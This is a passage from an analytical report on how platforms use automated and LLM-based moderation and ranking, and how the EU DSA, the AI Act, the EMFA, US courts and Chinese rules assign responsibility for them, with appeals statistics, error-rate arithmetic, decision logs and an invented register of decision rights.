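Complaints are a poor way to detect harms caused by a whole system, such as a feed that gradually favours hostile posts. Article 34 therefore requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services at least once a year. The assessment must cover illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to fundamental rights, elections and public debate, public security, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. Platforms must examine their recommender and moderation systems as possible causes, and take regional and linguistic differences into account.

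If a very large platform replaced half its reviewers with an LLM, it would have to cover the change in its next risk assessment, including how the model performs in smaller languages. It would have to assess the change before making it if the LLM counted as a new functionality "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. The company, which has an obvious interest in the outcome, is the first to judge whether the LLM meets that test.

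Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the company finds. The article lists examples, such as changing the recommender or putting more resources into moderation, but doesn't say which to choose. If a platform finds that giving replies a high weight in its recommender spreads hostility, it could lower the weight, warn people before they post an insult, or pay for an awareness campaign, and argue that any of these was proportionate. Regulators can challenge the choice, but the company usually knows far more than they do about what each measure would do.

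Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year to check whether they have met their duties under the law. The auditor can't have sold the company certain other services in the previous year and can't charge a fee that depends on the result. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the company has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to explain why it won't.

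### What the Commission has enforced

The Commission supervises the largest platforms itself. It can demand data and explanations of algorithms, carry out inspections, order interim measures and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X. The breaches concerned X's register of advertisements, researchers' access to public data and the misleading design of its blue check marks. None involved how X moderates or ranks posts, although the Commission had begun investigating X two years earlier.

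Several other cases come closer to the duties described here:

- In October 2025 the Commission made preliminary findings against Meta. On Facebook and Instagram, users who appealed apparently couldn't explain their side or add evidence. If that is right, even a careful reviewer would lack the information needed to correct a mistake.
- In January 2026 it opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of its Grok chatbot before adding it to the platform, after the chatbot had produced sexualised images of real people. It also extended its older investigation to X's switch to a recommender based on Grok.
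- In February 2026 it made a preliminary finding that TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced the risks of addictive features, including infinite scroll and its highly personalised recommender.

A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can respond to, so these cases are better evidence of how the Commission reads the law than of what the companies did. The TikTok case could be the most important for ranking, because it would mean that a platform can break the law through the design of its feed even if every post is legal and every user has received the right explanations.

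### Who must label AI-written news

The DSA mainly covers what platforms do with other people's content, but the EU's AI Act also applies to an organisation that publishes its own AI-written text. Article 50(4) requires the organisation to disclose that AI has generated or manipulated a text if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The organisation is exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

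The Digital Omnibus, an EU law that amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed several deadlines, but the transparency duties in Article 50 still apply from 2 August, according to the law firm Cobalt. Another firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), explains that companies supplying AI systems already on the market have until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output. A newspaper that publishes unreviewed AI text gets no such extension.

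The transparency duty falls on the newspaper as an organisation, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Its journalists, and freelancers who work on its behalf and under its control, don't count as separate users of the system. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcement. The Omnibus text from the Council of the European Union (2026) gives the Commission supervisory powers over AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines.

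The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) came out two weeks before the duty began to apply. The Commission describes human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment. Checking the facts is the minimum. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses it in practice.

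| What happens to an AI-written text on a public matter | Does it need a label? |
|---|---|
| An editor checks its facts and sources, and the newspaper takes responsibility for it | No |
| A second AI system reviews it and a person corrects the grammar | Yes |
| The newspaper's policy requires review, but nobody reviews this text | Yes |
| An editor approves it, then software rewrites part of the substance | Yes |
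| A chatbot writes a news summary that only the person who asked can see | No, because nobody has published it |

This standard is stricter than what many newsrooms seem to mean by approval. Under it, an editor who reads an AI draft closely but never opens its sources has arguably not reviewed the draft.

Enforcing the law will be harder. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) is voluntary, and the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. It lets media organisations that are subject to editorial standards rely on their existing procedures. Other publishers that sign it must name whoever holds editorial responsibility and describe the staff and procedures they use for review, but they don't have to document the review of individual texts. An authority that suspects nobody checked a particular article may therefore find a good policy but no record of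 whether anyone did. Not requiring these records spares small publishers a lot of paperwork and protects journalists' sources.

The Article 50(4) exception for reviewed text removes only the duty to label. A newspaper remains liable under ordinary law for a defamatory sentence, whether or not an editor checked it. The exception also means that readers need not be told that AI generated a text. Tagesspiegel, for example, would not have had to label Casdorff's AI-generated opinion pieces if it had properly reviewed them.

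The duty to label doesn't cover most answers from AI assistants, as the last row of the table implies. It is less clear whether the duty covers a search summary that thousands of people see in almost the same words. Other parts of Article 50 require suppliers to tell people they are dealing with an AI system and to mark its output so that software can recognise it. Neither the notice nor the mark shows whether an answer is accurate.

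### Who must warn a news organisation

The European Media Freedom Act, which has mostly applied since August 2025, gives news organisations a protection that ordinary users don't have. Under Article 18, a media organisation can declare to a very large platform that it is editorially independent and subject to recognised editorial standards. If the platform accepts the declaration, it must send the organisation its reasons before restricting content for breaking the platform's terms, and normally allow 24 hours for a reply. Other users get the reasons when the restriction takes effect.

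During this period, the platform can't act on a classifier's decision against a newspaper's post, however high the score. There are large exceptions, though, for when the platform acts against illegal content, protects children or reduces a systemic risk under the DSA. The journalist who posted screenshots of an extremist group's messages might qualify for the protection if she works for a recognised newspaper and posts through its account. But the platform could argue that it didn't have to wait because it had treated the screenshots as illegal terrorist propaganda.

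The declaration also includes a promise not to provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. This goes further than the AI Act. A newspaper that runs unreviewed AI summaries, as Politico did, can comply with the AI Act by labelling every one. But it could not truthfully make the declaration, so it might lose the 24-hour warning for its human-written journalism too.

Critics of such rules worry that propagandists will declare themselves to be media. Platforms can reject a doubtful declaration or consult a national regulator about it, so they make the first decision on who counts as a news organisation. The Act defines editorial responsibility as "effective control" over the selection and organisation of content. An editor-in-chief who leaves the selection to software would fit that definition poorly.

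### Is a feed the platform's own speech?

The United States has no general equivalent of the DSA. The outcome of American disputes about feeds mostly depends on two rules. The First Amendment to the Constitution limits the government's power to tell a publisher what to include. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

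Platforms want both protections, but the arguments for them are in tension. A company argues that its ranking is its own expression when it challenges a law that dictates its feed, but argues that a video in that feed is someone else's expression when a family sues over it.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned the first situation. Florida and Texas had restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But the majority wrote that a platform makes protected expressive choices when it applies its own content standards to a feed such as Facebook's, much as a newspaper does when it chooses what to print. The majority didn't decide whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. The state laws also required platforms to explain removals to users, and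 the Court told the lower courts to consider whether this burdened the platforms' expression too much. A duty to explain removals, which Article 17 imposes in the EU, may therefore be unconstitutional in the United States.

Justice Barrett agreed with the result but wrote separately about automation. She imagined platform owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let an LLM work out what is hateful, and asked whether a person with First Amendment rights has then made an expressive choice. She didn't answer, but thought technology might weaken the link between moderation and human expression.

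The answer could depend on how specific the prompt is. The employee who changed "use a slur against" to "contain a slur" decided what kind of speech her platform would carry, even though a model applied the rule. A one-word instruction leaves nearly all of that decision to the model, and perhaps to another company's training choices. The weights in a recommender are somewhere in between. People at X chose to penalise posts that users are likely to report, but they didn't choose which posts those would be.

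*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) involved the second situation. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after trying a "blackout challenge" from a video that TikTok had recommended to her. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned from *Moody* that if the recommendations are TikTok's own expression, Section 230 doesn't protect them. It let part of her mother's lawsuit proceed without deciding whether TikTok was liable. The court suggested the result might have been different if Nylah had searched for the video.

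The step from one case to the other is debatable. A newspaper's letters page expresses the editor's judgment, but the letters are still the readers' words, and Section 230 exists largely to stop courts from treating websites like the publishers of such letters. However, the lawsuit was about both the video and the fact that TikTok, rather than a user, sent it to a ten-year-old who hadn't asked for it.

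Other courts have ruled for the platforms. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston, because it regarded arranging and displaying content as part of publishing. In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a divided New York appeals court dismissed claims over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. The majority reasoned that Section 230 protected the companies if the recommendations were someone else's speech, and that the First Amendment protected them if the recommendations were their own. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Anderson*.

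Barrett's question has begun to affect court rulings. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit mostly declined to block a Californian law restricting personalised feeds for children, because whether a feed is expressive depends on how each platform's algorithm works. That gives companies a reason to show that people set their content standards. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage. The parties later settled.

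In 2026, plaintiffs had more success with claims that didn't depend on content. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who said their apps had harmed her mental health as a child, and awarded her $6 million. Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll because Section 230 limits companies' liability for other people's posts. The same week, in a case about children's safety, a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta under a consumer protection law. Jury verdicts don't bind other courts, but these suggest that American companies may face more liability for how a feed keeps people watching than for what it selects.

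### Human intervention in the service of the state

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, partly resemble the DSA. Services must tell users that they use recommendation algorithms and publish the basic principles behind them. They must also let users switch the recommendations off or choose ones that don't rely on their personal characteristics. This right isn't limited to very large platforms, so as written it is broader than the one in Article 38 of the DSA.

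Article 11 of the Chinese provisions also requires human intervention, but for a very different purpose from Article 20(6). Services must set up mechanisms for people to intervene, and must actively present information that conforms to "mainstream values" in prominent places, including the first screen of the home page, lists of trending searches, rankings and pop-up windows. Services that can influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the authorities.

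A European complaint handler is supposed to protect users from the platform's mistakes, while an employee who edits a Chinese list of trending searches is there partly to keep popular items the state dislikes from rising. Both arrangements give a person some authority over what the public sees, and the Chinese one may well give more in practice. But the Chinese employee uses that authority to enforce government standards, which the rules give users no way to contest. The moderators Zhao and Zhang describe, who learned to satisfy both the state and their employer, worked under this kind of pressure.

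### Who must do what

| Duty | Who has it | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a restriction to the user | Any company hosting users' content in the EU | The score, the threshold and how long a reviewer spent |
| Describe how recommendations work | EU platforms, except small businesses | The exact weights |
| Have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints | EU platforms, except small businesses | How much of each case a person must examine |
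| Offer a feed without profiling | Very large platforms in the EU | Which feed is the default |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Very large platforms in the EU | Which measures are enough |
| Pay for a yearly independent audit | Very large platforms in the EU | How far an auditor can see into a learned model |
| Label AI-written text on public matters, unless it has had real review and someone holds editorial responsibility | The organisation that publishes it in the EU | How to prove that a particular text had a review |
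| Warn a recognised media organisation before restricting its content | Very large platforms in the EU | How widely platforms will use the exceptions |
| Answer in court for harm from recommendations | Possibly platforms in the United States | Whether a recommendation is the platform's own speech |
| Provide for human intervention and promote approved content in prominent places | Recommendation services in China | What counts as "mainstream values" at a given moment |

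## Appeals, decision records and audits in practice

In the invented case of the journalist and her screenshots, the platform restored her account after nine days. If it had rejected her complaint, she could have taken the dispute further, but each later stage handles far fewer cases, and the people deciding may know less about what happened than the first reviewer did.

### From the notice to the Oversight Board

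| Stage | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The rule, the facts and any use of automation | The platform | Grounds for a complaint | It can leave out the score and the length of the review |
| Internal complaint | The user's explanation | The platform's staff, often with software | The decision stands or the platform reverses it | The second reviewer may repeat the first one's mistake |
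| Out-of-court body | The dispute, and the content if the platform sends it | Independent reviewers | A decision that doesn't bind the platform | Platforms often send nothing |
| Oversight Board (Meta only) | An appeal that Meta has already turned down or closed | Board members, who pick their cases | A binding decision on the post, and optional recommendations | It takes very few cases |

Nearly all disputes end at the platform. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports, from European Commission figures, that users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own systems. Platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million.

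Nine certified bodies now settle disputes out of court. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The centre received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about half of them within its remit.

The centre decides most cases without seeing the disputed post. The German article *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* reports that the centre reviewed the content in just under 3,000 of more than 10,000 decisions, and disagreed with the platform in 59% of those. In the other 7,000 or so, the platform sent nothing and the user won by default. Roughly 88% of all decisions therefore went against the platforms, but in about four-fifths of these the centre had not seen the content.

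The journalist would probably win this way too. Suspended accounts are the most common type of dispute, and Meta supplied the necessary content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible cases about Facebook and Instagram accounts. A default decision would give her a document in her favour that doesn't say whether her posts broke the rule, and the platform could ignore it. Some other winners probably don't deserve to win. Users won only about a third of the suspension cases that the centre could review, and if that share applied to all 4,600, some 3,000 of these users would have lost a proper review. (It may not apply, since Meta could be sending content mainly when it expects to win.)

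Where the centre did see the content, it thought that 63% of the posts platforms had left up should have come down, and that 52% of those they had removed should have stayed up. For hate speech that platforms had left up, it disagreed with TikTok in 83% of cases and with YouTube in 58%.

Less is known about what platforms do with these decisions. Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, writes that platforms have implemented many of them, but he runs the centre, and "many" does not specify a rate. Civil society groups obtained over 1,000 of the hate speech decisions, but the centre apparently knows of only a handful that platforms acted on.

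### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

The Commission's 30% describes decisions that somebody contested. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of all decisions that are wrong, $a_w$ the chance that a user appeals a wrong decision and $a_r$ the chance that a user appeals a right one. If the people who hear appeals never make mistakes,

$$\text{reversal rate} = \frac{\varepsilon\,a_w}{\varepsilon\,a_w + (1-\varepsilon)\,a_r}.$$

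Two invented platforms can have the same reversal rate with very different error rates.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 900 | 900 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Reversal rate | 30% | 30% |
| Error rate | 3% | 20% |
| Wrongful removals left after appeals | 2,100 | 19,100 |

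On platform A, 30% of wronged users appeal, compared with 4.5% on platform B. Platform B's appeal button may be hard to find, or its form may be available only in English. Someone who saw only the appeals could not tell the platforms apart. If platform B told its staff to reject every appeal, its reversal rate would fall to zero and it would look more accurate than platform A.

The Appeals Centre's 59% is even less representative, because it depends on who has heard of the centre and which content the centre can see. These figures are still useful for finding problems. If a platform loses most disputes under one rule, somebody should examine that rule, even though the share of bad decisions under it is unknown.

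### A report and an appeal that Meta closed automatically

On 17 September 2026 the Oversight Board decided a case about a Facebook video of a young woman who volunteers for a health education campaign. Somebody had used AI to alter a television interview with her. According to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), the altered version shows her announcing that she has a new official health role, exercising, and giving dietary advice while eating junk food. TechCentral.ie's *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security* reports that the video belonged to a series of fakes mocking her, some of which drew tens of millions of views.

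A user reported the video, and Meta automatically closed both the report and the appeal, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*. Engadget reports that Meta removed the video for bullying once the Board got involved, but Meta says on its own page that it found no violation and left the video up, and that the Board overturned this decision. On either account, the complaint seems to have reached a person only because the Board, which takes very few cases, chose it.

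A classifier that decides a report at least scores the post, even if inaccurately, but a rule that automatically closes old reports leaves the post up without any assessment. Meta has used such a rule. Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes a report about a fake nude image that closed automatically after 48 hours without review.

The Board decided a similar case the same day. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a fake video of a Scottish councillor making an inflammatory remark about refugees. The councillor and another person reported it and then appealed, but no person at Meta looked at the report or the appeal, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026). Another case concerned a reportedly AI-generated video of a woman that an Instagram user posted in September 2025. Meta's software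 had flagged the post as possibly harmful and likely to spread, but it was not a priority for human review, and the later appeal was not reviewed either.

The Board chooses cases that raise a problem, so these cases don't show how often Meta closes appeals unread. A reviewer also might not have changed the result. When the Board prompted Meta to examine the councillor's video, Meta still found no violation, and a minority of the Board agreed that the video wasn't hate speech. But a reviewer would have had to reach a judgment, which the councillor could then have disputed.

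Only a narrow part of a Board decision is binding. Meta must remove the video, and says it will also act on identical copies in the same context when that is feasible. The Board also made 12 recommendations in the two September cases, including one to prioritize the review of reported posts that are probably AI-generated. Meta has 60 days to respond to these recommendations but does not have to follow them. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*), but a response can be a refusal.

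### What a decision record has to contain

An appeal can establish that a decision was wrong, but finding out why usually takes a record made at the time, because people forget and settings change. For the journalist's suspension, the record would need to include roughly the following, with invented version numbers and times.

| What the log holds | Entry | What someone can work out from it |
|---|---|---|
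| Policy and prompt | Extremism policy, version 14; prompt, version 31 | Whether the prompt made an exception for reporting |
| Model | The vendor's model, version of 2 March | Whether it had changed since the platform's last test |
| Score and threshold | 0.86 against 0.80 | That the old threshold of 0.90 would have spared her |
| Approval of the settings | The manager's name, the date and the test results she saw | That she knew of 230 wrongful suspensions a week |
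| The reviewer's screen | One screenshot and the score | That he couldn't see her explanation without opening the post |
| The reviewer's time | 20 seconds, with a target of 180 cases an hour | How much of a check this was |
| Outcome | Suspended at 14:02, confirmed at 15:03 | How long software alone had decided the matter |

The platform could lawfully leave most of this out of the notice it sends her under the DSA, but whoever hears her appeal should see all of it, and so should an auditor.

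The log also has to keep decisions that were later replaced. In a case about a speech in Pakistan's parliament, which the Board decided in 2024, Meta's systems had flagged a video 45 times. Two reviewers then reached opposite conclusions, and specialists eventually found no violation. A log with only the final decision would omit the reviewers' disagreement and make the case look easy.

Even a complete log can't fully establish how a decision was made. If it records a review time of twenty seconds, that is how long the screen was open, and the reviewer may have looked away for ten of them. If the vendor withdraws the old model, nobody can run the post through it again. An LLM's written explanation belongs in the log, but it should be treated as another model output because the stated reason may not be what produced the score.

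Moderation records need little storage, since a million decisions a day at two kilobytes each take up two gigabytes. Ranking records need much more. If a feed has 100 million visits a day, shows 35 posts per visit and stores sixty four-byte predictions per post, the log grows by 840 gigabytes a day. A platform could instead keep full records of one visit in a thousand, which would take less than a gigabyte a day, and record every post's daily viewer count and the version of the weights in use. These records could show the war photographer which rule limited her audience to 300, but not why each of her other followers missed the picture.

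### A register of decision rights

A log records who or what settled a case, while a register sets out in advance who is supposed to settle it and who answers for the result. The platform and people in this register are invented.

| Step | Accountable person | What software may do alone | The person's powers and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the rules | Ilse Brandt, head of policy | Nothing | Must publish every change |
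| Turn the rules into prompts | Owen Pryce, policy engineer | Nothing | Must test new wording on 3,000 labelled posts |
| Choose the model | Marta Kowal, head of machine learning | Nothing | Can refuse an update; must pass on known weaknesses in writing |
| Set thresholds, and the default for cases nobody reaches | Dev Anand, head of enforcement | Nothing | Can't lower a threshold without a recent measurement of what reviewers catch |
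| Remove posts automatically | Dev Anand | Remove posts above the threshold | Can switch this off for any rule or language |
| Review doubtful posts | Ruth Okello, head of review | Put the queue in order | Sets the time per case and what the screen shows |
| Rank posts | Jonas Lind, head of the feed | Score and order posts | Must approve every change to the weights |
| Decide complaints | Claire Duval, head of appeals | Collect the log; restore a post provisionally | Can reverse any decision; doesn't report to Anand |
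| Measure errors | Samir Haddad, head of audit | Draw the sample | Can raise a threshold at once; reports to the directors |

Under these rules, the journalist would probably have kept her account. Kowal would have had to pass on the vendor's warning about quotations, and Anand could not have lowered the threshold to 0.80, because nobody had measured how many mistakes the reviewers caught.

The register doesn't list reviewers as accountable, although they decide individual cases. Okello answers for those decisions because she controls how much time and information reviewers get. A reviewer who ignores a clear rule still answers to her. Listing a reviewer in the register would make him what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for failures he had little control over.

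A company should regularly compare the register, which records formal authority, with the log, which shows effective authority. If the log shows that an engineer changed a threshold and Anand approved it three weeks later, the register is wrong about who sets thresholds. The register can also be wrong in ways that are harder to notice. If Lind approves 200 changes a month because test results favoured each one, the measure used in the tests has more influence on the feed than he does.

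### Measuring errors by language and group

Haddad can't use appeals to find the error rate, but he can estimate it with a blind check of a random sample, the same check needed to interpret an override rate. If the platform confirms 2,000 suspensions a week and 184 are wrong, a random sample of 400 would include about 37 of the wrongful ones, whether or not anyone complained.

The size of the sample determines how much he can learn about small languages. For an error rate $p$ and a sample of $n$ decisions, the 95% margin is about

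$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Suppose 10% of removals are wrong. A sample of 10,000 removals might contain only 50 in Kiswahili, which gives a margin of error for that language of about 8 percentage points, nearly as large as the error rate. Sampling 400 removals from each language reduces the margin to 3 points. The overall error rate is then the average of the rates for each language, weighted by that language's share of all removals.

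Missed violations are harder to count because they are rare. On the invented platform described earlier, with a million posts a day, 2,600 of the 958,000 posts that software left up broke the rules, so a random sample of 1,000 of those posts would contain about three violations. Haddad can sample more heavily from posts that scored just below the threshold and correct for this in the calculation, but he still needs some of the lowest-scoring posts, because they would include violations that the classifier doesn't recognise at all.

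He also has to decide what the rate is a percentage of.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted posts | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Permitted posts that the platform removes | 1,000 | 300 |
| Violating posts that the platform removes | 9,000 | 2,700 |
| Share of removals that are wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Share of permitted posts that come down | 1% | 3% |

The same share of removals is wrong in both languages, but a person who follows the rules is three times as likely to lose a post in language B. Published figures often don't make clear whether they are a share of removals or a share of posts that follow the rules. York and McSherry cite leaked documents according to which Meta's algorithms for finding terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This is presumably a share of deletions, since deleting 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts would have left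 little Arabic on the site.

Comparing groups of people, such as religious minorities, is also hard because a platform often doesn't know who belongs to them and arguably shouldn't. It can instead compare posts about a group, or ask volunteers to share their data, though volunteers may not be typical of the group. The experts also have to know the language well. York and McSherry cite a 2025 report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, which found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili data, partly because companies hired few annotators who spoke those languages. If the same annotators judge the audit sample, the audit will count their mistakes as correct answers.

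### What the published DSA audits can show

Very large platforms pay for yearly audits under the DSA, and they published the first round in late 2024. Accounting and consulting firms did most of the auditing, checking the law's duties one by one. They generally found that companies met most duties, often with comments, and failed some. Some auditors gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so their reports were least useful on several of the most disputed questions.

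These audits test whether a company meets its legal duties, which isn't the same as testing whether its decisions are right. The journalist's platform might well pass the part of the audit that covers complaints if it has a working form, trained staff and a written procedure. An auditor who looked only at those would not discover the 184 wrongful suspensions a week. Article 37 doesn't require auditors to publish their own figure for the error rate in each language. Without a log, they also couldn't reconstruct how the software and reviewers reached a given decision. For a recommender, an auditor can check that the published description matches the settings, but testing whether the feed makes people more hostile is much harder because it takes an experiment on users.

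Auditors could partly fill this gap by drawing the random sample themselves. The company would still supply the posts, but it could not choose the ones that make it look good.

### Recommendations from EFF and the Oversight Board's new research

York and McSherry work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group. In July 2026 they published eight recommendations, six of which are mainly for companies:

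- use automation to help human moderators, not replace them
- disclose when and how automation affects decisions
- audit the systems regularly for bias, especially in low-resource languages, vulnerable communities and conflict zones
- let users appeal and add context, with prompt decisions by people
- assess the effect of moderation on human rights and publish the results
- audit outside vendors against the same principles

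The other two ask lawmakers not to require automated moderation, explicitly or in effect, and not to dictate platform design in ways that favour or disfavour particular expression. A law that required removal within an hour, for example, would leave platforms little alternative to automated moderation, even if its text did not require automation.

EFF also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards from civil society groups. They allow automated removal, with or without human review, when there is "sufficiently high confidence" in its quality and accuracy. This is looser than the first recommendation.

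a more practical one. Few people would want a reviewer to confirm every exact copy of a known image of child abuse. But a company can only justify its confidence with measurements like Haddad's, and the principles don't say how accurate is accurate enough.

On 1 October the Oversight Board opened research on using LLMs for moderation, meant to produce guidance for the whole industry. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks for public comments on how LLMs compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when cases should go to a person, how well LLMs handle small languages, images, video and audio, and how to design appeals and audits. The Board will also draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. It could learn more from this access than any outsider knows, but others won't be able to check its conclusions unless Meta lets it publish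 the data.

The research has so far produced comments but no findings. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that campaigns against online antisemitism, submitted one in October. The group cites coded language (such as a juice box emoji standing for Jews), abuse in usernames and audio, and lenient treatment of accounts with many followers. An audit that sampled only the text of posts would miss much of this.

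### Cost, speed, gaming and privacy

Having people review appeals is expensive, though perhaps less so than it sounds. If the 165 million contested decisions were spread over two years and each took five minutes, reviewing them would take about 3,800 people across all the platforms involved, working seven hours a day, five days a week. Facebook alone had about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023. Reviewing a sample costs far less. If three experts each judged 400 decisions a month in each of 30 languages, at five minutes per judgment, the work would take 3,000 hours a month, or about 20 full-time staff.

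Delay is a more serious problem, because a post about today's protest is worth little by the time an out-of-court body rules on it three months later. *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, a study by the European civil society organisation ECNL, finds LLMs most promising for procedural tasks such as sorting complex cases, explaining decisions, speeding up appeals and finding systematic errors. A model could provisionally restore a post when the appeal looks strong and leave the final decision to a person. This would mainly help people whose posts were wrongly removed, and would not help the campaigner, who complained that a post stayed up.

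Openness also helps people evade the rules. A spammer who knows that the threshold is 0.80 can rewrite an advert until it scores 0.79. That is a good reason to keep live thresholds from the public, but not from auditors or the people who hear appeals. Companies can manipulate the process too, for instance by making appeals harder to file, so a random sample is the better measure.

The Appeals Centre said in its first report, which covered November 2024 to August 2025, that it had received no content from YouTube and could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. YouTube replied that the centre lacked the safeguards for sharing users' data, according to Black Belt News Network. This privacy concern is reasonable when a case involves private messages or somebody else's account, but weaker when a user asks the centre to review her own deleted video, since she could consent to the transfer. The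 problem also extends beyond YouTube, as the share of cases in which platforms send content has plateaued.

The hardest objection to answer is that these reviews change nothing. Hughes argues that non-binding decisions still matter, because platforms must engage with them in good faith and regulators can use the patterns found across thousands of them. But he told Courthouse News that regulators must decide when a pattern becomes a matter of systemic compliance. Until they do, a platform can restore the journalist's account and leave the threshold at 0.80. A company that wanted its appeals to have more effect could give Duval one more power in the register: if appeals overturn more than a set number of decisions under the same rule in a month, Anand must retest the threshold and publish the result.
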